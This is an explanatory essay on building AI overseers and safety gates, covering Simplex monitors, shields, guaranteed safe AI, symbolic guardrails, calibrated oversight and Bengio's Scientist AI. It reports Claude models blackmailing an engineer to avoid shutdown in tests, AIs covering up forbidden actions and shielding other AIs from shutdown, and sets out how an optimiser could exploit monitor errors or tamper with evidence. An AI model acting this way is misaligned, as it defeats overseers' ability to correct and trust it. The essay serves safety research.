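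In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls an input "dangerous" if an AI that receives it would have a real chance of going rogue successfully. His approach first gets an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, but the AI also has to behave well on dangerous ones. An overseer receives dangerous inputs as part of its job, because every time it decides whether to release a payment or open a valve, it could do harm that people might not discover until later. Its builders can test it on fake payments, but it may be able to tell that they are fake.

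### How far alignment training carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence on part of this problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they studied why some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and didn't fully apply when a model acted on its own with software tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, which included many stories about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

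The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the tests. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

They then got the same improvement with a twenty-eighth as much data, using very different examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. Training on cases like the test didn't reliably have this wider benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

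These results are fairly encouraging for anyone training an overseer. Practice at giving advice improved the model's own conduct, and a gate's job of judging another system's proposals is close to giving advice. The results also suggest that the company should teach its overseer why contamination matters, rather than train it only on a long list of forbidden solvents.

The same work gives reasons for caution. Training directly on test-like cases can make a model look safe without making it much safer, which makes bad behaviour harder to detect. After training on documents about Claude's values, models still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. For an overseer, the answer about its own beliefs is the important one. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and say they lack systematic evidence about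 how the methods scale with model size.

Lindsey was less hopeful seven months later, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AIs had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training can generalise widely when researchers choose the examples well.

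Neither of them tests Dai's worry directly, because that worry is about a change in ability, and the advice experiment moved a model of fixed ability into a new kind of situation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes a little closer. In it, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had used. This shows that people can apply the same training methods to a larger model, but not that a small model with good values would keep them if it became more capable. The study also covered only faults that existing tests could already measure.

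In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current LLMs pretty well aligned. evhub would probably choose the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of Claude 3 Opus over that of a typical human, but is still very worried about alignment in future systems. This is a reason for the chemicals company to choose an overseer from among models that people already understand fairly well, and to give it a job that such a model can do.

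## When can a simple checker restrain a complex optimiser?

Some overseers don't need values. For decades, engineers have used small programs with fixed rules to restrain much more complex systems. The engineers have to check that the rules are right and that the program applies them correctly, but they don't have to check whether the program is aligned.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program called Auto GCAS then took over the controls and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

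### A backup that takes over

Auto GCAS is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system. A simpler, verified backup controller does the job less well but can keep the system safe. A monitor, also verified, switches to the backup when the system nears the edge of the region where the backup can still save it. In the F-16, the pilot is the unverified controller, and the backup's only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up.

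Airliners use a similar idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex controller for everyday flying and a second one based on the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The monitor has to switch early enough. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed v, the wall is a distance d away, and the brakes can slow the car at a rate b. The car needs v²/2b to stop, so it is safe only if

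v² ≤ 2bd

A car 40 metres from a wall, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second squared, can stop in time only if it is travelling at 20 metres per second or less. At 25 metres per second it needs 62.5 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set in which the backup can keep the system from ever breaking one. The monitor has to keep the system inside the smaller set. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers must work out this boundary separately for each system.

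The monitor checks only the state of the system and the command it has just received, so it doesn't need to understand the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying safety therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. In principle, then, the capability gap doesn't matter. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for machines run by large AI models. Engineers would let the AI act only while the conditions behind their safety argument hold, rather than try to verify the AI itself.

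### Working out which actions to block

A monitor can also block individual actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give a learning agent a *shield*, in effect a table of permitted actions. They calculate it in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

In one of their examples, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank on as little energy as possible by opening and closing a valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second whether it is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after every change.

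The calculation treats this as a game against an opponent who chooses the flows. It starts with every state in which the tank is neither overflowing nor dry, then removes any state from which no action is sure to keep the tank within the remaining states. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the calculation repeats until there is nothing left to remove. The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of the surviving states whatever the opponent does. In whole litres, and for a valve that is free to move, the result is:

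| Valve now | Water level (litres) | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open |
| Closed | 2–93 | Open or stay closed |
| Closed | 94–99 | Stay closed |
| Open | 1–3 | Stay open |
| Open | 4–97 | Stay open or close |
| Open | 98–99 | Close |

Suppose the valve is closed, the level is 95 litres, and the agent tries to open the valve. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring the level to 101. The shield blocks the action, although the tank would still be within its limits after two seconds. Some blocks are false alarms, since opening the valve might have done no harm if someone was running a bath. But Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. The designers would need a more precise model to get fewer false alarms without risking an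 overflow.

They also tested shields on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car and an Atari game. The shielded agents obeyed the rules and performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned faster. But the shielded agents didn't necessarily learn to be safe. In one version, the shield replaces a forbidden action with a safe one, and the agent receives the reward as if its own choice had earned it. Such an agent may go on choosing forbidden actions indefinitely, so its operators can never remove the shield.

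### From the tank to the solvent

The chemicals company could put a shield on each of its own tanks. The solvent plan is harder because the tank has four advantages that the plan mostly lacks.

The first is a known model. An engineer can measure how fast water enters a tank, but to predict where a solvent will be in six years, the overseer needs to know about the rock under the plant, the bacteria that break the solvent down, and how much solvent workers will spill. It could use wide ranges for what it doesn't know, but it would then have to refuse much more. If the tank's inflow could be anything from 1 to 30 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 9 litres instead of 93. If the true value falls outside the range, there is no guarantee. The shield calculation counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the agent, because the shield only has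 to work in environments that fit the model.

The tank also has a one-line rule. The company could write down limits for known pollutants in nearby wells, but not for the unforeseen breakdown product in the earlier example. "Don't harm the neighbours" would cover that product, but no program can calculate a table from those words.

The checker also needs a safe state to fall back to. The company often has one, because it can refuse a plan and carry on as before, though refusing an urgent repair to a leaking pipe would be dangerous too. But going back to the old solvent is a safe fallback only until the new one is in the ground. The wells could test clean for five years after contamination had become inevitable, just as the speeding car is bound to crash before it hits the wall. A monitor that watches the wells would act too late, so a gate has to check the plan before the first delivery.

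Finally, the agent in the tank example can only move a valve, so it can't alter the shield. Where the main controller might be hostile, engineers can physically separate it from the checker. *S3A* (2012) describes designs that put the monitor and backup on their own processor, and uses Simplex to guard against malware in the main controller. F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The air force can accept this because its pilots don't want to hit the ground. The company's optimiser, however, would gain from a weaker overseer, and it has email, spare cash and rented computers.

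So the company can use shields for its valves, and perhaps for simple limits on payments. Shielding the solvent plan would require a much bigger model and a much better rule.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to provide both. Their approach has three parts: a safety specification; a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; and a *verifier*, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may produce a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and should, where feasible, overstate the range of possible outcomes. It also has to represent cases in which nobody can give sensible probabilities.

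The company might require its optimiser to submit the solvent plan with a proof that, in an agreed model of the local groundwater, the chance of any well exceeding a set limit within fifty years is below 0.1%. The overseer would only have to check the proof, which can be far easier than finding one, and a sound proof checker works equally well however capable the optimiser is. The capability gap would then matter much less for the proof, but people would still have to get the model and the specification right.

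Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this level of confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair but limited, because an optimiser, unlike a bridge, might search for conditions that the theory left out.

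Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

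If the world model is learned from data, people might not have to write down all of chemistry, but they then have to decide how far to trust what the model has learned. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) finds that accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through the observations it receives, the way a planner scores its predictions, or the updates it makes afterwards.

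A defender of provable safety replied to Dickson in the comments on the post, agreeing with most of the specific points but not the conclusion. The commenter acknowledged that people have made little use of formal methods so far, but argued that AI systems are likely to become much more mathematically sophisticated within a decade and that adversaries will become more powerful. This is a good answer to the worry that proofs will be too hard to find, but a weaker answer to Dickson's point about data, because better theorem proving doesn't provide data about what lies under the chemical plant.

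### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The UK has funded an attempt to build these components through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, a government agency that backs ambitious research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

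The programme has since moved away from that plan. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme moved £18 million from this work to tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and gives priority to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects and has cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

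Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems as the tools mature, and one application in the thesis is a main controller with a monitor and a backup, as in Simplex. But software is an easier place to start, because a program's code is nearly its own world model. Ammann points out that verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The chemicals company could use software like this to protect its overseer and the connections to its valves and bank accounts. This would help a great deal with the fourth condition, but the company would still have little help predicting where the solvent goes.

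### Is containment undecidable?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

If such a procedure existed, we could use it to determine whether any program T that is harmless in itself ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program would be harmful exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would show whether T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the harm-detecting procedure can't exist either.

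The proof is sound, but a gate doesn't have to decide every case. It can approve the programs it can verify and refuse all the others, including T followed by something harmful. The proof does show that a gate that always gives an answer and never passes a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones. How much this matters depends on whether anyone wanted those programs. The company can also insist on plans that are easy to check, for instance by requiring every program to stop after a fixed number of steps, so that the overseer can simulate its whole run.

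Simplex monitors and shields mostly avoid the undecidability problem because they check each action as it arrives and never analyse the program that chose it. The problem returns if the action installs new software that will act without supervision, and a cautious gate should refuse such an action unless it can verify the software. The undecidability result is therefore a weak argument against gates in general, though a much stronger one against any promise that a gate will never wrongly allow or wrongly block an action.

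### How far written rules go for AI agents

A strict gate might still refuse so much that the optimiser becomes useless. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured this for AI agents that use software tools. They studied *symbolic guardrails*, ordinary program code that checks an agent's action against an explicit rule. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

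Few published tests of agent safety and security include rules specific enough to enforce. Of 80 such tests, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Code could enforce more of the requirements in three detailed sets of rules, written for an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant that handles medical records. Of their 126 requirements, code could enforce 93, or 74%, and simple checks were enough for 95% of those 93.

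Without the guardrails, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test, even though the rules were in their instructions. The stronger model broke rules less often. In the airline tasks, GPT-5 did so 20% of the time and the older GPT-4o 52%. With the guardrails, the figure was necessarily zero, because the code rejected every such action. The agents also completed slightly more tasks on average, and in the car test their success rate rose from 59% to 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest that when the code blocks an action, the agent learns from the error message what was wrong and then finds a permitted way to do the job.

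This is good evidence that a strict gate doesn't have to ruin an agent's work, at least if the agent is trying to help. A profit maximiser would use the same error messages to learn which plans the gate lets through.

The 74% figure doesn't apply to the company as a whole. It comes from agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, and an AI had written the medical rules. None of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks. The figure also gives every requirement equal weight, whether it prevents a rude message or a fatal dose. The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense, which is what a rule against harming the neighbours needs most.

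### Holding down the average

For harms that nobody can define in code, a gate can ask several imperfect overseers for their opinions and adjust its caution as the results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a guarantee attached. Their method needs a safe baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. Each overseer i gives every proposed action a score qᵢ(a), and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline:

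Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system then picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the optimiser's own rating and λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action it observes the loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise, and updates its caution:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept, and η is the step size. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, one harmful outcome raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless outcomes therefore cancel out a harmful one, which is how the rule holds harm to about one action in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of actions grows. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, because when λ is high enough the system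 always picks the baseline.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each problem, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored the fixes after seeing only a few files each. Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29% of the problems but let through a flawed fix 55% of the time. With a target of 5%, the method let through a flawed fix 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems, against 12% for always choosing the safe baseline. The weak overseers kept the stronger agent to the target but gave up most of the extra problems it could have solved. In a text-based adventure game, the method cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

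The proof assumes that every action except the baseline, doing nothing, gets some penalty. If the optimiser finds a harmful plan that all the overseers score exactly like doing nothing, its penalty is zero and no amount of caution will block it. A plan that they score almost like doing nothing gets a tiny penalty, so blocking it would require the system to be extremely cautious about everything else.

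The system also has to find out what harm it did. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when this information is delayed, but with an added term in the allowance for extra harm. If the system acts at a steady rate, that term equals the delay divided by the time the system has been running. For groundwater contamination that takes six years to appear, the term falls to 1% only after 600 years.

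Even with instant feedback, the guarantee covers the average, not any particular action. A target of 0.1% would allow one disaster in every thousand plans, and the system becomes more cautious only after a disaster. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside a check on each action. For the solvent plan, the overseer would have to estimate the harm before anyone buys the solvent. Nobody can write down the full model, so the overseer would have to learn much of it from data.

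## Can an AI that only predicts harm serve as the checker?

An overseer that learns about groundwater from data can't be certain what the solvent will do. It can still estimate the chance of harm, and a gate can block any plan for which the estimate is too high. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build an AI that only makes predictions of this kind. He calls it *Scientist AI*. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit in Montreal, LawZero, to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

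Scientist AI is the predictor in the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed that year. It would only estimate harm for the gate, and would never suggest a plan or make a payment.

### A predictor with no goals

Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that an AI can do serious harm on purpose only if it has both the ability and the intention. An overseer must be very capable to foresee harm, so Bengio tries to remove the intention. He compares the predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preference among outcomes. Similarly, a good climate simulation gives the same forecast whether or not people will react to it foolishly.

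An overseer with goals might benefit from giving a false answer. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared a dishonest AI monitor to a corrupt prison guard. He also said that AI models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. An overseer that protected the optimiser in this way would be worse than none, because the directors would be relying on it.

Bengio thinks today's training gives models goals nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for answers people like. Scientist AI would use the same kinds of neural network and much the same data, but its builders would change how they present the data and what they reward.

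Most text would enter the training data as a record that somebody said something, for example "The supplier's 2025 brochure stated that the solvent is harmless." Only proofs, the outputs of computer programs and direct measurements would enter as plain facts. To explain the brochure, the predictor has to assign a probability to the statement "The solvent is harmless", and it can also assign probabilities to other causes, such as the supplier's wish to sell the solvent. The gate can then query the predictor about whether the solvent is harmless. Given the same query, an ordinary language model is more likely to answer as some person would.

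The builders would reward the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of past data, never for anything that happens after someone acts on its answers. Bengio points out that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and an idea researchers had long considered, has a reason to influence the future if it is rewarded for its future accuracy. It could lie to get more computing power, or make the world easier to predict by getting everyone killed.

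A forecast can still change what it describes. If an estimate of negligible risk leads the company to stop testing its wells, the risk goes up. In LawZero's design, the system therefore looks for an estimate that will still be right after people react to it. If several estimates qualify, a written rule outside the predictor determines which one is used.

The predictor has no goals, but someone could still turn it into a dangerous agent by using it as the oracle in a program like lc's paperclip maximiser. Bengio himself intends to build an agent in roughly this way, with a safety check on each action.

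Plain statements may also not keep their plain meaning. The verified facts come mostly from mathematics, programs and science, but many of the gate's questions will be about people. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that meanings drift. For example, "this well is safe" might come to mean "an inspector would call this well safe". This is part of the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is getting a model to report what it has worked out rather than what a person would say. Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor might still fail to report some of what it has worked out, but people could trust its confident answers. That would be enough for a gate, which can block a plan whenever the predictor's answer is uncertain.

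### Keeping the cautious theories

An honest predictor may still favour the wrong theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive an upper limit on the risk, which can hold even then. They start with a list of theories about the world and give each a *prior*, its probability before any data arrive. They then multiply each prior by the probability of the observed data under that theory and rescale the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities are the *posteriors*.

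Suppose the company's overseer has three theories about the solvent, with priors of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. It then gets results from a test site that had probabilities of 0.90, 0.16 and 0.04 under the three theories. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing these by their sum, 0.50, gives the posteriors below. The harm is fairly mild, a well closing for a month, and the directors will accept a 3% chance of it.

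| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Chance that a well closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria destroy the solvent | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Some solvent reaches the wells | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Bacteria turn the solvent into a poison | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The obvious estimate is the average, weighted by the posteriors:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0229

The average is below 0.03, so a gate that uses it approves the plan. If the posteriors are sound, approval is right in the sense that about 2.3% of such plans would close a well. But only one theory is true of this solvent, and if it is the poison theory, the risk is 90%.

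The cautious gate ranks the theories by posterior and drops those with too little support. It keeps the theory in place n if

pₙ ≥ α × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where p is the posterior and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. At α = 0.05, the theory that some solvent reaches the wells stays in, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98. The poison theory drops out, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest remaining estimate is 0.05, so the gate blocks the plan. At α = 0.01 the poison theory stays in too, the estimate rises to 0.9, and the gate again blocks the plan.

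Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true chance of harm ≤ highest estimate among the theories kept

for every action at every step. The proof depends on how far the true theory's posterior can fall through bad luck. If the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior does not rise on average. The chance that this quantity ever grows to 25 times its starting value is therefore at most 1 in 25.

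If the poison theory is true, its prior of 0.25 means that the inverse of its posterior starts at 4. For the posterior to fall to 0.01, the inverse would have to rise 25-fold to 100, which has a probability of at most 4%. A gate with α = 0.01 therefore has at least a 96% chance of never dropping the theory. At α = 0.05 the guaranteed chance is only 80%, and in the example that gate has already dropped the true theory. If the directors' limit were 10%, it would approve a plan with a 90% chance of closing a well.

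The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. If nobody has thought of the poison and the predictor can't generate the idea either, no choice of α helps. A richer list of theories is less likely to omit the true one, but it leaves less prior probability for each theory. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a true theory 100 bits long starts at about 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be even smaller. The gate then has to include many far-fetched theories, some of which will predict disaster from almost anything.

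Another result applies when the data are independent draws from an unchanging process. After enough data, the gate can rely on the theory with the largest product of posterior and estimated harm, which in the example is the poison theory. But the theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough, and the optimiser's plans keep changing the process that produces the data.

### Slot machines that explode

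Bengio and colleagues tested these gates on a simulated gambling problem, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. An agent has up to 25 turns to choose among ten arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has ten features that are on or off, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. The agent learns about the pattern from its rewards. But if a single reward goes above a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous, as with the solvent.

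One gate, the "cheating" gate, was given the true chance of an explosion. With a strict limit it prevented nearly all deaths. With a limit of 10% per turn deaths were common, as expected, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying. The gate that used the average also prevented deaths when the limit was strict. With looser limits the agent died often and generally earned less than with the cheating gate.

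The cautious gate's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the gate rarely blocked anything, so the agent died often but earned more reward, up to the point where early deaths reduced it. With α near 0, the gate blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, the gate performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

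The experiment gives only weak support for using the cautious bound in practice. Because the 1,024 possible patterns are all equally likely at the start, the guarantee is meaningless unless α is below about 0.001, and a 90% guarantee needs α below about 0.0001. With α near zero, the gate blocked almost everything. Larger values of α worked better than the theorem promises when the researchers counted all actions together. But for actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the gate usually underestimated the danger when α was large. A company that chose α for good average results could therefore have the least protection against the most dangerous plans.

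### Could training produce a dishonest predictor?

All of this assumes that the predictor reports its estimates honestly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is very unlikely to produce a dishonest one. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even after a guardrail filters them, raise the odds of some chosen harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers.

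The researchers consider harms that need many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrong approvals for each user. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

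A network with random settings is therefore almost never dangerous, but training might change that. The researchers group networks by *loss*, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply the share within a group. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

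chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. This is because the dangerous share is at most C × R in each group, and therefore overall.

The argument therefore depends on the reasons for expecting C and R to be small. For R, the researchers give a geometric argument. In the simplest case, a network's errors can point equally easily in any of d directions, and a harmful plan depends on m of them, so those m directions carry on average m/d of the total error. If d is 10,000 and m is 100, that average is 1%. Suppose a dangerous network needs 5% of its error in those directions. By the researchers' formula, fewer than one network in 10⁸⁹ would reach that share. For C, they argue that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training could favour dangerous networks only by accident.

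The argument for R is good if errors spread out evenly. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate can fail if errors about harm hardly affect the loss, so they require training to include enough questions about safety. Nobody can compute C or R directly. A search could refute a small R by finding many dangerous networks, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small. Random networks are rarely good predictors, so researchers can't measure what share of good predictors are dangerous just by sampling at random.

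The safety case also assumes that the data and priors do not favour any outcome, that some theory available to the predictor is true, and that the ideal predictor is itself safe behind its guardrail. This last assumption does not follow from the safety of each separate answer. If the company approves 100 plans, each with an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. The case also applies only to a predictor trained from scratch by the new method. Adapting an existing language model would lose the guarantee, though Bengio thinks it would probably still help.

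The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, questions designed to fool the predictor, or agents built on top of it. In the chemicals company's case, if the predictor approved the solvent because nobody had enough data about the bacteria, that would be an honest mistake, and a profit maximiser may well design its plans to fool the predictor. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the overseer has no hidden goals, but not the claim that it can tell harmful plans from harmless ones.

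LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, acknowledges most of these limits. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true where hidden goals are concerned, since a predictor that misreports harm to serve a hidden goal is also inaccurate. But the trade-off in the slot-machine experiment was between safety and useful work, and an honest predictor doesn't remove that trade-off.

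### Vague words and cautious answers

Bengio's approach has an advantage over hand-written rules, which couldn't express "Don't harm the neighbours". In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that nobody can write a formula for harm where people and society are involved. Scientist AI would take the rule in ordinary language and assign a probability to each possible meaning. If the meaning is unclear, its answer becomes less certain and the gate will probably block the plan. Bengio thinks the public should decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, preferably through democratic institutions.

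This handles vagueness safely, but it can block acceptable plans. Suppose there is a 30% chance that "harm" includes extra lorry noise, and the solvent plan is certain to cause some. The predictor then has to put the chance of harm at 30% or more, and the gate will block the plan even if the water is safe. The directors could reword the rule to allow noise, but they would have to do the same for every other acceptable side effect that might count as harm. Bengio and colleagues' theorem takes the definition of harm as given, and they acknowledge that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

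Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, asked whether the predictor might always answer "I don't know". Bengio replied that people should want this answer on serious safety questions when the predictor really doesn't know. That is a good reply for a single catastrophic decision, provided that refusing is safe, but a less good one for a company that makes thousands of decisions, because the optimiser is most useful when it finds plans nobody has tried, and there is the least data about those plans.

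The 2024 work lists this as an open problem, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One possible remedy is a mentor who shows the system examples of safe behaviour. The company's chemists could do this for familiar solvents, but probably not for a process that only the optimiser understands.

### Errors that an optimiser can find

A neural network that estimates harm will make mistakes, and the optimiser can gain by exploiting them. When 80,000 Hours asked Bengio about this, he called the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because there is always some way past an imperfect guardrail. He has two replies to this problem.

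He would have the predictor estimate how far to trust its own answers. Suppose it puts the chance of contamination at 0.05%, but with a range from 0.01% to 0.4%. If the limit is 0.1%, the gate should block the plan because the top of the range exceeds the limit. This will stop many plans that exploit the predictor's errors. It won't stop a plan for which the estimate and the range are both wrong, and a strong enough search may find one.

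He would also train the agent and the guardrail together, as parts of the same network, so that the agent never learns to seek out cases where the guardrail is unreliable. This is probably the better protection, but it gives up the arrangement the directors were considering. Builders who can train the agent not to exploit the guardrail have already made the agent much safer. If somebody else built the agent, or it is already running, the only protection left is the guardrail's own caution. The company could try to stop the agent from learning from past refusals, but would then lose the benefit that helpful agents got from error messages in the airline and car tests.

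The optimiser could also corrupt the evidence. Suppose the overseer learns about harm from a laboratory's database of well tests. "Harm" could mean either that a well is contaminated or that the database shows contamination. While the database is accurate, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities doesn't change. If the optimiser deletes one bad result, the new data favour the database theory, and the overseer starts to learn that unrecorded contamination doesn't count as harm.

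Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will very probably keep both theories under consideration until the first act of tampering. If tampering also counts as harm under the contamination theory, the gate can block that first attempt. But the gate must block every later attempt too, because a single successful deletion weakens the theory the gate relies on. Labelled data give some protection, since the predictor can assign a low probability to the claims in a supplier's brochure. They give less protection against a faulty or hacked sensor, because direct measurements enter the data as facts.

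### Cost and timing

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over every theory of the world. A neural network would have to approximate them and search for a cautious theory each time the gate made a decision. Wiblin suggested that a predictor as capable as the system it checks would roughly double the cost of computing. Bengio agreed, but said a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in harm. That may be true for familiar harms, but it is hard to reconcile with his criticism that a smarter agent can find loopholes in today's small monitors. The company should probably budget for a predictor about as capable as its optimiser.

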